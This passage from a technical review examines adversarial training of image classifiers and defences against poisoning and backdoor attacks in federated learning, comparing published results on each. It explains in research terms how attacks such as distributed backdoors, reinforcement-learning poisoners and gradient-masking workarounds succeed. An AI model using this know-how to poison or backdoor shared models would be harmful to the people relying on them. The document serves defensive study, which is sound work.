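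Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, showed that the method could be made to work by starting the single step from a random point within the limit instead of from the original image. All the networks below used the same techniques to speed up training, and Wong and colleagues tested each with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
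|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8 levels | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 levels | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 levels | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

Wong and colleagues suggest that the training examples have to cover the whole attack class. FGSM from the original image changes each value by the full 8 levels or not at all, so the training examples include no changes in between. A random start adds these intermediate changes, but a 16-level step pushes them back to the edge of the allowed range.

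"Fast Is Better Than Free" concludes that defenders need strong attacks only for testing, not for training. This is the most direct challenge to the practice of training on the strongest known attack, and part of the evidence for it is very good. For small networks trained on handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.3, the paper reports accuracy under the exact worst case, which a verification method computes instead of searching for it. Against changes of up to 0.1, this accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. The computation was too large to repeat at 0.3, so the comparison covers only attacks much smaller than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, PGD training was 4.6 percentage points better than the best FGSM run under the same conditions. A defender with little computing power might accept that loss for a fivefold saving in time, but FGSM training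 also carries the risk of a sudden collapse in robustness.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. A network that has been gaining resistance to PGD suddenly loses it, often within a single pass through the training data. At the same time, its accuracy under the single-step training attack jumps, so the defence appears to have improved if it is tested only against that attack.

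Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, showed what changes inside the attack class when training collapses. They repeated Wong and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images, and saw a collapse in the 71st. For each image, they then tested 100 points along the direction of the single-step change, from almost no change to the full 8 levels. After the collapse, the network labelled many images correctly at both ends of this line but incorrectly somewhere in between. For example, it might recognise a dog in the original picture and after the full-size change, but mistake it for a cat when the change was half as large.

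Kim and colleagues define distortion as the share of such images among those that the network labels correctly at both ends:

distortion = (images also misclassified at some point in between) ÷ (images correct at both ends).

Distortion stayed at zero throughout training with multi-step attacks. With single-step training, it first appeared in the epoch when resistance to PGD fell, and when it temporarily disappeared, the resistance returned. This timing strongly suggests that distortion and the loss of resistance are two signs of the same failure.

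This is the clearest case of protection against a strong attack failing to cover a weaker one. The half-size change is weaker in the everyday sense and lies well inside the attack class, but the network learned to handle only full-size changes. The minimax argument still holds because its floor depends on the most damaging change, which need not be the largest. Once the network could handle the full-size change, that change was no longer the attacker's best response, and training against it no longer raised the floor.

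Kim and colleagues' remedy is to keep the single gradient calculation but check a few evenly spaced points along the line. The network then trains on the smallest change that fools it, or on the full-size change if none does. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 test images, including accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | AutoAttack | Training time |
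|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 hours |
| Single step with three checked points | 87.7% | 50.5% | 32.3% | 3.9 hours |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6% | 49.7% | 34.8% | 4.5 hours |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 hours |

The collapsed network was more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. This should arouse suspicion in any test, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so an attack close to the strongest possible cannot raise accuracy. The checked points prevented the collapse, but the seven-step search still gave a clearly better defence.

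*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a one-step version of another attack, so the problem is not limited to FGSM. Wong and colleagues proposed a safeguard that takes little compute: run PGD on a small batch of training images at intervals and stop training when accuracy drops. For the run that started from the original image, stopping early raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 38.86% but left clean accuracy at only 71.14%.

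### Obfuscated gradients and the defences that failed

Obfuscated gradients, the weakness that Athalye and colleagues exploited in seven image defences, make a network's mistakes hard to find with a gradient search. For example, a defence may round every colour value to one of a few levels. A slight change to a pixel then usually rounds to the same level, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. This gives the attacker's search no direction to follow, although a change large enough to cross a rounding threshold may still fool the network. Randomly resizing the picture has a similar effect because the gradient differs from one run to the next. Very long chains of computation can also hinder the search by making gradients vanish or explode.

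Athalye and colleagues designed a countermeasure for each case. Against rounding, the attacker runs the real defence to get the output but computes the gradient as if rounding had left the picture unchanged. This gradient is approximate but usually good enough to guide the search. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. They also examined PGD training, which did not share the weakness. Wong and colleagues noted in 2020 that it had remained robust while most other defences had been broken.

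Researchers responded by including adaptive attacks in their own tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, although the original papers had attempted adaptive evaluations. People who design a defence are often poorly placed to find the attack that defeats it, because they have already fixed every problem they could think of.

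### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Attacks designed by hand for each defence take a lot of time and are hard to compare. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different measures of error. The third looks for the nearest image that the network misclassifies, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as a success only if the classifier withstands all four attacks on it.

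The choice of attack can noticeably change the measured accuracy of even a sound defence. When Croce and colleagues tested one robust network on 50 photographs, it kept 58% accuracy under ordinary PGD but only 52% after the first two parts of AutoAttack. *RobustBench* ranks classifiers by such results. It generally accepts only networks that have usable gradients, make no random choices and do not run a search while classifying, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. It also invites researchers to submit stronger attacks, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

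These are the best results on its main rankings as of spring 2026:

| Test images | Limit on changes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds, larger pictures) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The leading CIFAR-10 figure is almost 28 percentage points above Mądry and colleagues' 45.8%, although AutoAttack is a harder test than 20 steps of PGD. Much of the improvement came from scale. According to RobustBench, the leading network trained on 300 million synthetic images on top of the 50,000 photographs in the original training set. Networks of moderate size do much worse. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares recent add-on defences,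 which still leave CIFAR-10 accuracy under strong attacks at roughly 50%.

Progress on these rankings has since slowed or moved elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones, notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024. Robustness may also have a ceiling below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robustness on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90% as networks and training sets grew, partly because some of the altered pictures also fooled people.

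Even a good standard test can overstate how well a defence works. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, appeared to raise the leading CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. When testers combined AutoAttack's PGD method with the gradient approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used against rounding, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the add-on. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the combined attack, compared with 42.66% for the network without it. The protection from adversarial training held up in both cases, but the add-on's apparent gain disappeared.

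### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

The best robust CIFAR-10 network is 5.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which reaches 99.5%. It is only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary network on its own ranking, but that gap understates the accuracy lost through protection because the ordinary network is smaller and had far less training data.

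Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training method, since the networks also differ in design. Bunzel therefore matched robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design where published figures existed. The average loss of accuracy was 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit and 7.9 under the ℓ∞ limit, 8.5 for ImageNet, and 14.0 for CIFAR-100. The ℓ2 average covers only nine models and the CIFAR-100 average only ten, and the published accuracies come from different training recipes. Still, it is fairly clear that the loss is larger on the hundred-class task than on the ten-class one, and larger when the attacker has more freedom.

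The trade-off can be reduced, however. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, reaches 83.08% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures and 41.80% under attack. Compared with the most robust network on that ranking, it gains nearly 8 points on unaltered pictures and loses less than one point under attack. A company that expects few attacks would probably prefer it.

### Attacks outside the trained class

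All the figures above come from attacks of the kind used in training. Tramèr and Boneh found that accuracy can collapse when the attacker can also use one more type of pixel change. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained one CIFAR-10 network against PGD with the ℓ∞ limit and another against PGD with the ℓ2 limit, then tested each on twelve attacks.

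Eight of the twelve attacks came from Kaufmann and colleagues, who in 2019 built a set to represent changes that a defender had not foreseen. They include artificial snow, wood grain, wavy distortion and a kaleidoscope pattern, which the attacker adjusts to do as much damage as possible. Dai and colleagues added one attack that warps the picture by moving pixels slightly and another that shifts its colours.

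| Test attack | Trained on ℓ∞ changes | Trained on ℓ2 changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| ℓ∞ changes | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| ℓ2 changes | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| Warping | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Colour shifts | 56.3% | 33.7% |
| Snow | 36.8% | 24.6% |
| Kaleidoscope pattern | 39.4% | 30.1% |
| Wood grain | 64.2% | 70.9% |
| Average over all twelve attacks | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| Worst of the twelve for each image | 1.3% | 0.1% |

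Some protection may have carried over to colour shifts and wood grain, since the ℓ∞ network kept more than half its accuracy against them. But the comparison includes no ordinary network, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from the training and how much from the attacks being mild. The failure against warping is much easier to interpret. Moving the edge of a dark object by a fraction of a pixel can change a colour value by far more than 8 levels without looking different to a person. A picture changed that much is outside the trained class, so the floor doesn't apply to it.

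Both defences fail almost completely if the attacker can choose among all twelve, despite their average results. Even simple changes of geometry or colour can greatly reduce accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites findings that leading classifiers are vulnerable to rotations and shifts of the image. It also cites an attack that changes hue and saturation but not brightness, which cut the accuracy of image networks on CIFAR-10 below 10%.

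Training for the worst case can even make a classifier worse at handling unplanned changes. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Fog is an unfavourable example, since adversarial training helps on average across the whole collection of blurs, noises and weather effects. But some systems, such as road cameras, have to work in fog.

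### Adding new attacks to a robust classifier

A defender who learns of a new attack can add it to the attack class and retrain from scratch, but this takes a long time and leaves the old classifier exposed in the meantime. Dai and colleagues studied a quicker method called continual robust training. The defender first trains the classifier for 100 epochs against the known attacks, then trains the existing network for ten more epochs each time a new attack appears, to adapt it to that attack.

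Training a network against a new attack can make it less robust to an earlier one. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 changes and then trained it further on warping alone. Accuracy against warping rose from 2.1% to 54.5%, but accuracy against ℓ2 changes fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training goal. Before choosing a label, a classifier gives each possible label a score, and h(x) denotes the list of scores for picture x. The penalty is proportional to

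mean over x of [ max over permitted x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ],

which is the furthest that an attack can move the scores, averaged over the training pictures. The reasoning starts from a theorem about two attacks. If L₁ is the network's average loss under the more damaging attack and L₂ its average loss under the other, then with high probability

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · (s₁ + s₂) + D.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the furthest the scores move under each attack, on average, M measures how sharply the loss can change with the scores, and D shrinks as the sample of pictures grows. A network whose scores barely move under either attack must therefore have similar losses under both. But the first round of training can penalise only the movement under a known attack, so experiments must test whether the scores also barely move under an unknown one.

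On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on ℓ2 changes withstood warping on 48.2% of images with the penalty, compared with 2.1% without it. Further training on warping alone then reduced accuracy against ℓ2 changes by 7.6 points with the penalty, instead of 24.3. But the penalty also lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and increased the initial training time from 8.7 hours to 17.2.

Dai and colleagues then introduced warping, ℓ∞ changes and colour shifts one after another. In each round they also trained the network on the earlier attacks, with more training on those where it performed poorly. The table compares the final network with alternatives. The second-to-last column gives accuracy when the attacker picks the most damaging of the four attacks for each image.

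| Method | Clean accuracy | Average over four attacks | Worst of the four | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual training with the penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 hours |
| Continual training on the worst known attack for each image, no penalty | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 hours |
| New training on the worst of all four attacks | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 hours |
| New training on one randomly chosen attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 hours |

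The penalised network has the best average, and its worst case is only 2.5 points below that of a method that takes more than twice as long. But continual training without the penalty does slightly better in the worst case for the same total time, so the penalty's main benefits here are higher clean accuracy and faster updates. Each update took about 3 hours with the penalty and between 4 and 8.5 hours without it, although the initial training took longer with the penalty.

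Continued training on old attacks was essential. When each update used only the newest attack, the worst-case figure after the last round was 19.2% with the penalty and 2.5% without it. An update can also weaken the network against attacks it has not yet trained on. After the initial training with the penalty, the network withstood ℓ∞ changes on 34.0% of images. The first update trained it on ℓ2 changes and warping, which cut this figure to 15.4%, and it did not recover until ℓ∞ changes were added to the training.

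The gains also shrink as the list of possible attacks grows. In a separate experiment with a weaker penalty, a network trained only on ℓ2 changes withstood the worst of all twelve attacks on 5.9% of images, up from 0.1%. No penalty Dai and colleagues tried in that comparison raised the figure above 8.4%. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all known attacks gave better protection than continual training, so a defender who has time to retrain may still do better that way.

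## Federated learning: a defence trained against learning attackers

Federated learning lets many devices train one model without handing over their data. Suppose that a hundred phones are learning to recognise handwritten digits. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of them. Each phone trains the model on its own pictures and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the weights. The server then combines the updates:

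new model = old model + η · Aggr(updates),

where η is the step size and Aggr is the server's aggregation rule. The simplest rule, FedAvg, takes the average. Because the pictures never leave the phones, the server cannot easily check whether an update is honest. An attacker who controls a few phones can therefore damage the model while it is still learning, and can spread the damage over hundreds of rounds.

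### Poisoning and backdoors

In an untargeted model poisoning attack, the attacker tries to make the shared model as inaccurate as possible. In a backdoor attack, the attacker leaves accuracy on ordinary pictures unchanged but teaches the model to give a chosen label to any picture containing a trigger, such as a small coloured pattern. The attack success rate for a backdoor is the share of pictures with the trigger that get this label.

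Plain averaging offers no protection. Suppose three honest phones propose changes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to one weight, while two malicious phones propose −20. The average is −7.4, which ruins the weight. The median is 0.9, much closer to the honest average of 1.0, but the attacker has still pulled it down slightly and can do so again in every round.

Other rules cap the size of each update (norm bounding), discard the highest and lowest values before averaging (trimmed mean), or keep only the update closest to the rest (Krum). FLTrust relies on a small set of trusted pictures that the server holds. Some defences limit or remove suspicious neurons after training.

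The settings of these defences are hard to choose by hand. Li and colleagues tried several limits for norm bounding on CIFAR-10 against the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each malicious device plants only part of the trigger. Tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.05 cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 43.9%, but also cut ordinary accuracy from 63.1% to 36.1%.

### Attackers that learn

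Inner product manipulation (IPM) and the local model poisoning attack (LMP) both look only one round ahead. IPM pushes the combined update away from the honest direction, and LMP solves a new optimisation problem in each round. Li and colleagues class both as non-adaptive because neither takes the server's defence into account. Under the stricter definition of a fixed attack, LMP is borderline because its updates depend on how training is going.

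In 2022, Li, Sun and Zheng introduced an attacker based on reinforcement learning. It uses the server's models to estimate what the training data look like, builds a simulated federated-learning system, and trains in the simulation until it has a policy that does lasting damage. A backdoor version followed in 2023.

*Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this attacker with three older attacks. The table gives the shared model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 20 of the 100 devices are malicious. The third older attack, explicit boosting, exaggerates the malicious updates.

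| Server's rule | Explicit boosting | IPM | LMP | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Krum** | 72.4% | 70.3% | 72.8% | 9.0% |
| **Median with norm bounding** | 70.9% | 73.6% | 60.5% | 11.5% |
| **Median** | 44.8% | 73.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| **FLTrust** | 57.9% | 67.1% | 73.1% | 64.5% |

Random guessing would score 10%. Krum defended well against all three older attacks but failed badly against the learning attacker, which is a strong argument for including such attackers in training.

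But the learning attacker did not always do the most damage. Explicit boosting hurt FLTrust more, for example. Wang and colleagues tested five standard rules in five settings, and in seven of the 25 combinations one of the older attacks lowered accuracy more than the learning attacker did. With norm bounding alone on evenly distributed MNIST digits, LMP cut accuracy to 19.4%, while the learning attacker cut it only to 57.5%. If the learning attacker could also have used LMP, a true best response would have done at least as much damage. So a defender who trains only against the learning attacker may be training against an attack much weaker than the worst case.

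### The meta-Stackelberg defence

Li and colleagues' defence is a policy that chooses the server's protections in each round. The server moves first in their game. The state is the shared model, but a modern network has too many weights for a policy to take as input, so the policy receives only the model's last two hidden layers. The server's action is only three numbers: a cap on the size of updates, the share of extreme values to discard, and a setting for repairing suspicious neurons.

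The reward is the negative of the model's loss after repair. In every round, the server scores a repaired copy but keeps training the unrepaired model. It applies the repair only at the end of training or when a device leaves. This lets the policy learn to protect devices that leave early as well as those that stay to the last round.

The server cannot practise on the real system, so it builds a simulated one. It starts with a small sample of real pictures, 100 for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10 in the main setup, and uses a generative model to produce many more. The simulation has ten devices instead of a hundred. Where the server does not know how many devices are malicious, it assumes the worst within a plausible range. Pre-training then repeats these steps 100 times:

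1. Draw ten attacks from the list of possible types.
2. For each attack, copy the current policy and adapt the copy to that attack.
3. Let the attacker train against the adapted copy.
4. Improve the copy against the retrained attacker.
5. Move the original policy towards the average of the ten copies.

The aim is a policy that becomes good after a little adaptation. In symbols, pre-training looks for

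max over θ of { mean over ξ of J(θ′, φ*_ξ) }, where θ′ = θ + η∇J.

Here θ is the policy's weights, ξ is the type of attack and J is the defender's total discounted reward. The policy after one step of adaptation is θ′, η is now the size of that step, and φ*_ξ is the attacker's best response to θ′. Li and colleagues call the solution a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium. The Bayesian formula instead uses the policy's reward before adaptation. Both formulas take the worst case within each type of attack but average across types, so a rare type can still do a lot of damage.

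A toy example shows what this kind of training produces. Suppose a policy is a single number, the ideal setting is 2 against one attack and 10 against another, and adaptation covers half the distance to the ideal. The attackers do not react. A policy that starts at 4 adapts to 3 against the first attack and to 7 against the second. The average change is +1, so the next iteration starts at 5. Training settles at 6, which is 4 away from both ideals. From there, the defender adapts to 4 against the first attack or 8 against the second, which is 2 away from the ideal in each case. Training therefore produces a starting policy that is useful to adapt from but may perform poorly without adaptation.

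Once real training begins, the server adapts the policy for the first 50 rounds on MNIST, or the first 100 on CIFAR-10. It estimates the reward from generated pictures and from rough reconstructions of the phones' pictures, which it derives from their updates, because it can't measure the model's loss on the originals. It also tries to reconstruct any backdoor trigger. Li and colleagues blur the reconstructed pictures to protect privacy, though some users may object to the server reconstructing their pictures at all.

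They also prove that pre-training converges. Within a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², it finds a pair of policies that neither side can improve by more than about ε through a small change. This is weaker than a true equilibrium, since a large change might still help the attacker. Each iteration needs samples in proportion to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many samples in total. The proof covers a version of the method that uses second derivatives, while the experiments use Reptile, which omits them and needs less computation.

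### Why train against learning attackers?

*A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper on an early form of the defence, distinguishes "uncertain" attacks from "unknown" ones. An attack is uncertain if the server trained against it but does not know whether it is present, and unknown if the server never trained against it. Learning attackers are meant to stand in for unknown attacks.

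Li and colleagues chose these attackers for three reasons. The attackers plan for the long term, can imitate any attack with the same goal, and can combine several existing methods, using reinforcement learning to tune the mixture.

The claim about imitation matters most for the minimax argument, because it would put every other attack with the same goal inside the class used in training. It holds for an attacker with unlimited freedom. In the experiments, however, Li and colleagues reduced the attacker's choice to three numbers, as they did for the server, and made all the attacker's devices act alike. Such an attacker cannot produce every possible update, so the training class is much smaller than the argument requires. Experiments would have to show whether protection extends beyond that class.

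The wording of the claim has also changed. Pan and colleagues wrote that a defence against learning attackers "could potentially safeguard the system against other (less potent) attacks". By 2024, Li and colleagues wrote of both a guarantee and "a good starting point" for adaptation. These claims differ, because if the worst-case policy guaranteed enough protection against weaker attacks, the server could use it without adapting it.

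### Pre-training on fixed and on learning attackers

The experiments used 100 devices, and the server selected 10% of them in each round. Training ran for 500 rounds on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues distributed the images unevenly by splitting the devices into ten groups, one for each class, and sending half of each class's images to its group. Most backdoor attacks controlled five devices, but DBA controlled twenty. The number of malicious devices in untargeted attacks is ten in the main text but twenty in the appendix.

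They compared three versions of the defence that differ only in the attacks used for pre-training. All three adapt once the real attack begins.

| Version | Attacks in pre-training | Under LMP | Under the learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta-RL** | No attack, IPM, LMP and two fixed backdoor attacks | Works well | Adapts slowly on MNIST and fails on CIFAR-10 |
| **Meta-SG** | Learning attackers | Works well, though LMP is unknown to it | Adapts quickly |
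| **Meta-SG+** | All of the above | Slightly better than meta-SG | Adapts quickly |

Meta-RL is a good defence against the attacks used in its pre-training. On CIFAR-10 it also handled mixtures of attacks that were absent from its pre-training, although the pre-training had included the component attacks separately. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate. BFL is a fixed backdoor attack that uses the whole trigger.

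| Attack | FedAvg | FLTrust with neuron repair | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DBA** | 70.1% / 78.2% | 66.2% / 99.5% | 67.0% / 28.4% |
| **IPM and BFL together** | 31.0% / 82.2% | 68.2% / 2.7% | 69.5% / 0.3% |
| **LMP and DBA together** | 11.2% / 18.2% | 60.3% / 84.2% | 69.3% / 21.4% |

Meta-RL is weak against the learning attacker because it was trained only against attackers that never respond to the defence. As Pan and colleagues point out, a learning attacker can learn to evade whatever policy the defender adapts to, so meta-RL's protection against weak attacks did not extend to this stronger one.

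Meta-SG, which was trained against learning attackers, transferred much better to fixed attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* that an earlier version of meta-SG kept accuracy near 90% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10 under the learning attacker. Against LMP, which it had not seen, it was slightly worse than meta-RL, by less than five percentage points once training had nearly converged. The same pattern appeared under IPM. An operator who knows that a server will face only these fixed attacks should therefore choose meta-RL, just as the provider in the two-filter example should choose filter A if it expects only the weak attack. Few operators know that much, and losing five points matters little compared with withstanding an attacker that defeats meta-RL on CIFAR-10.

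However, the learning attacker in these tests was at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues trained it before the first round against the pre-trained defence policy, which the server then changed during the attack. The attacker could still react to the state of the shared model, but it had not been trained against the changed policy. In the equilibrium, the attacker responds to the adapted policy, so a harder test would train the attacker against the defence after adaptation.

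### Did protection carry over to other attacks?

Li and colleagues also tested meta-SG on MNIST against two adaptive attacks it had not seen. The table compares these with the trained attack and the fixed IPM attack, using average accuracy after 250 rounds. With no attack and plain averaging, accuracy was 90.16%.

| Test attack | In pre-training? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning attacker with three dials** | Yes | 86.52% |
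| **Adaptive version of LMP** | No | 86.92% |
| **Learning attacker with one dial** | No | 87.21% |
| **IPM** | No | 89.51% |

All three unseen attacks did less damage than the trained one, as the strong-to-weak claim predicts. Li and colleagues find it interesting that the defence did even better against the two unseen adaptive attacks. This result was to be expected for the attacker with one dial, because the attacker with three dials can do everything the one-dial attacker can. The adaptive LMP attack is a better test of generalisation because it reads the honest devices' updates in every round.

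The differences between the adaptive attacks are only 0.40 and 0.69 percentage points. Li and colleagues fixed the random seeds, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much the figures would vary with other seeds. It is safest to conclude that the unseen adaptive attacks did about as much damage as the one used in training.

The backdoor results on MNIST include an exception. The table gives attack success rates after 250 rounds, so lower rates are better for the defender. CRFL defends by limiting the size of updates and adding noise.

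| Attack | Krum | CRFL | Meta-SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BFL (fixed)** | 82.57% | 42.53% | 0.86% |
| **DBA (fixed)** | 43.92% | 21.50% | 22.56% |
| **Learning backdoor attacker** | 99.01% | 89.94% | 21.02% |

Meta-SG trained against the learning backdoor attacker, yet the fixed DBA attack succeeded slightly more often, by 1.5 points. A gap this small, measured with fixed seeds, is weak evidence. The comparison is also unequal, because DBA had four times as many malicious devices by default. *SoK* (2026) reviews distributed backdoor attacks and addresses how to separate the effect of splitting the trigger from that of adding attackers. Still, meta-SG did no better than CRFL against DBA, so learning brought no benefit against this attack.

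Meta-SG failed much more badly when the server did not know the trigger. Li and colleagues pre-trained it on CIFAR-10 with triggers generated by a model to do as much damage as possible, then tested it against a learning attacker that used an ordinary fixed pattern. The attack still succeeded nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. When the server knew both the trigger and the target label, and trained on the devices' real data, meta-SG removed the backdoor almost completely.

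The generated triggers were the strongest the server could find, but the ordinary pattern lay outside the family of triggers that the defence had learned to handle. Protection improved considerably when the server also tried to reconstruct the trigger during the attack, which gave it information that training on generated triggers had not supplied. When the server knew the trigger but not the target label, the results were unstable because the policy sometimes defended the wrong label.

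### What the starting point is worth

Li and colleagues tested what each half of their method contributed by removing one half at a time under the fixed IPM attack. In one version, the server used the pre-trained policy without adapting it. In the other, it adapted a policy that started from random weights.

| Defence under IPM | MNIST, 250 rounds | CIFAR-10, 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-training only** | 61.25% | 12.80% |
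| **Adaptation only** | 41.34% | 37.55% |
| **Both** | 89.51% (meta-SG) | 68.62% (meta-RL) |
| **No attack, FedAvg** | 90.16% | 70.82% |

The last two rows come from other experiments in the same paper. The paper reports CIFAR-10 results for meta-SG under IPM only in graphs, and does not specify which pre-trained policy it used in the first row, so the comparison with the full method is approximate. The gaps are so wide that this hardly affects the conclusion that neither half of the method works alone, but the two together nearly restore the accuracy of an unattacked system.

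Pre-training alone did very poorly on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging reached 13.69% under the same attack, so a server using the unadapted policy was slightly worse off than one with no defence. A pre-trained policy can therefore be a good starting point for adaptation without offering any protection by itself.

Li and colleagues blame the difference between the simulation and the real system, which is plausible because the simulation had a tenth of the devices and mostly artificial pictures. If the tested policy was meta-RL, it had been trained against IPM, so that difference is the only obvious cause. If it was meta-SG, the unfamiliar attack may also have contributed. In both cases, a floor measured in the simulation did not hold in the real system.

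The quality of the simulation also affects the full method. On MNIST, meta-SG's accuracy under IPM fell from 89.51% to 85.47% when the server began with 60 real pictures instead of 100, and to 69.02% with 20, a sample that contained no examples of two of the ten digits. A biased sample also reduced accuracy, to 75.72% when 70% of the labels were for one digit.

Simpler rules do nearly as well against this fixed attack. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust kept 68.28% accuracy under IPM without pre-training, a third of a percentage point below meta-RL. The reason to use the more complicated defence is that fixed rules often fail against learning attackers and mixtures of attacks.

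### A guarantee based on similarity

Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect protection against unseen attacks. Their Proposition 1 compares the policy's reward under a new attack, V_new, with its average reward under m training attacks, V_train. Both count the reward after adaptation. The proposition states that

|V_new − V_train| ≤ (2ηG²/m) · Σ ‖d_new − dᵢ‖ + [(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)] · ‖d_new − d̄‖.

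Each d is a probability distribution over the ways an attack and the system's reactions to it can unfold in a run of H rounds, and d̄ is the average over the training attacks. G is an upper bound on how steeply the reward can change with the policy. The double bars stand for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

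This formula does not measure an attack's strength. The distance between a strong attack and a weak one is the same in both directions, so training on one weak attack and testing on one strong attack gives the same bound as the reverse. The bound also applies whether the new attack is more or less harmful than the training attacks. Proposition 1 therefore concerns how similar attacks are, and does not support the idea that training on strong attacks prepares a defence for weak ones.

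The bound also becomes useless very quickly. Li and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and simulated runs of H = 200 rounds for MNIST, for which

(1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 86.6.

The proof caps each round's reward at 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every run's total reward lies between 0 and 86.6, so two runs can never differ by more than 86.6. When the new attack has no overlap with the training attacks, the second term alone already allows a difference that large, so the proposition doesn't narrow the range of possible differences.

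Long runs make such cases common. Suppose the server trained on a single attack, and the new attack copies it except for a 1% chance in each round of sending an update that the old attack never sends. The chance that a 200-round run contains no such update is about 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. The distance between the attacks is then about 0.87, and the second term allows a difference of about 75 out of a possible 86.6. If the new updates appear in 5% of rounds, the distance exceeds 0.9999, even though the two attacks may be almost equally harmful.

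The bound can be loose even for attacks that the server trained on. If the server trained on ten attacks that do not overlap, each one is at a distance of 0.9 from their average, and the bound's second term is about 78. The proposition therefore does not explain the good experimental results against adaptive LMP and IPM.

### Later defences and stronger attacks

More recent work supports making the server adaptive. *FedStrategist* (2025) trains an agent to choose among averaging, the median and Krum in each round. In its tests, with five malicious devices out of twenty, no fixed rule was best in every setting, and Krum failed completely when the devices' data differed greatly.

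Wang and colleagues' own defence, AdaAggRL, also uses reinforcement learning but relies on a different signal. The server estimates what data each device is training on and checks whether the estimate stays stable over time, since an honest device's data should not change much. The policy then uses these estimates to weight each device. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 74.5% and 75.8% under all four attacks, including the learning attacker that had defeated Krum. But Wang and colleagues leave attacks designed against AdaAggRL itself to future work, and suggest that an attacker might try to keep its apparent data stable. Until someone tests such an attack, the results show little more than resistance to four known methods.

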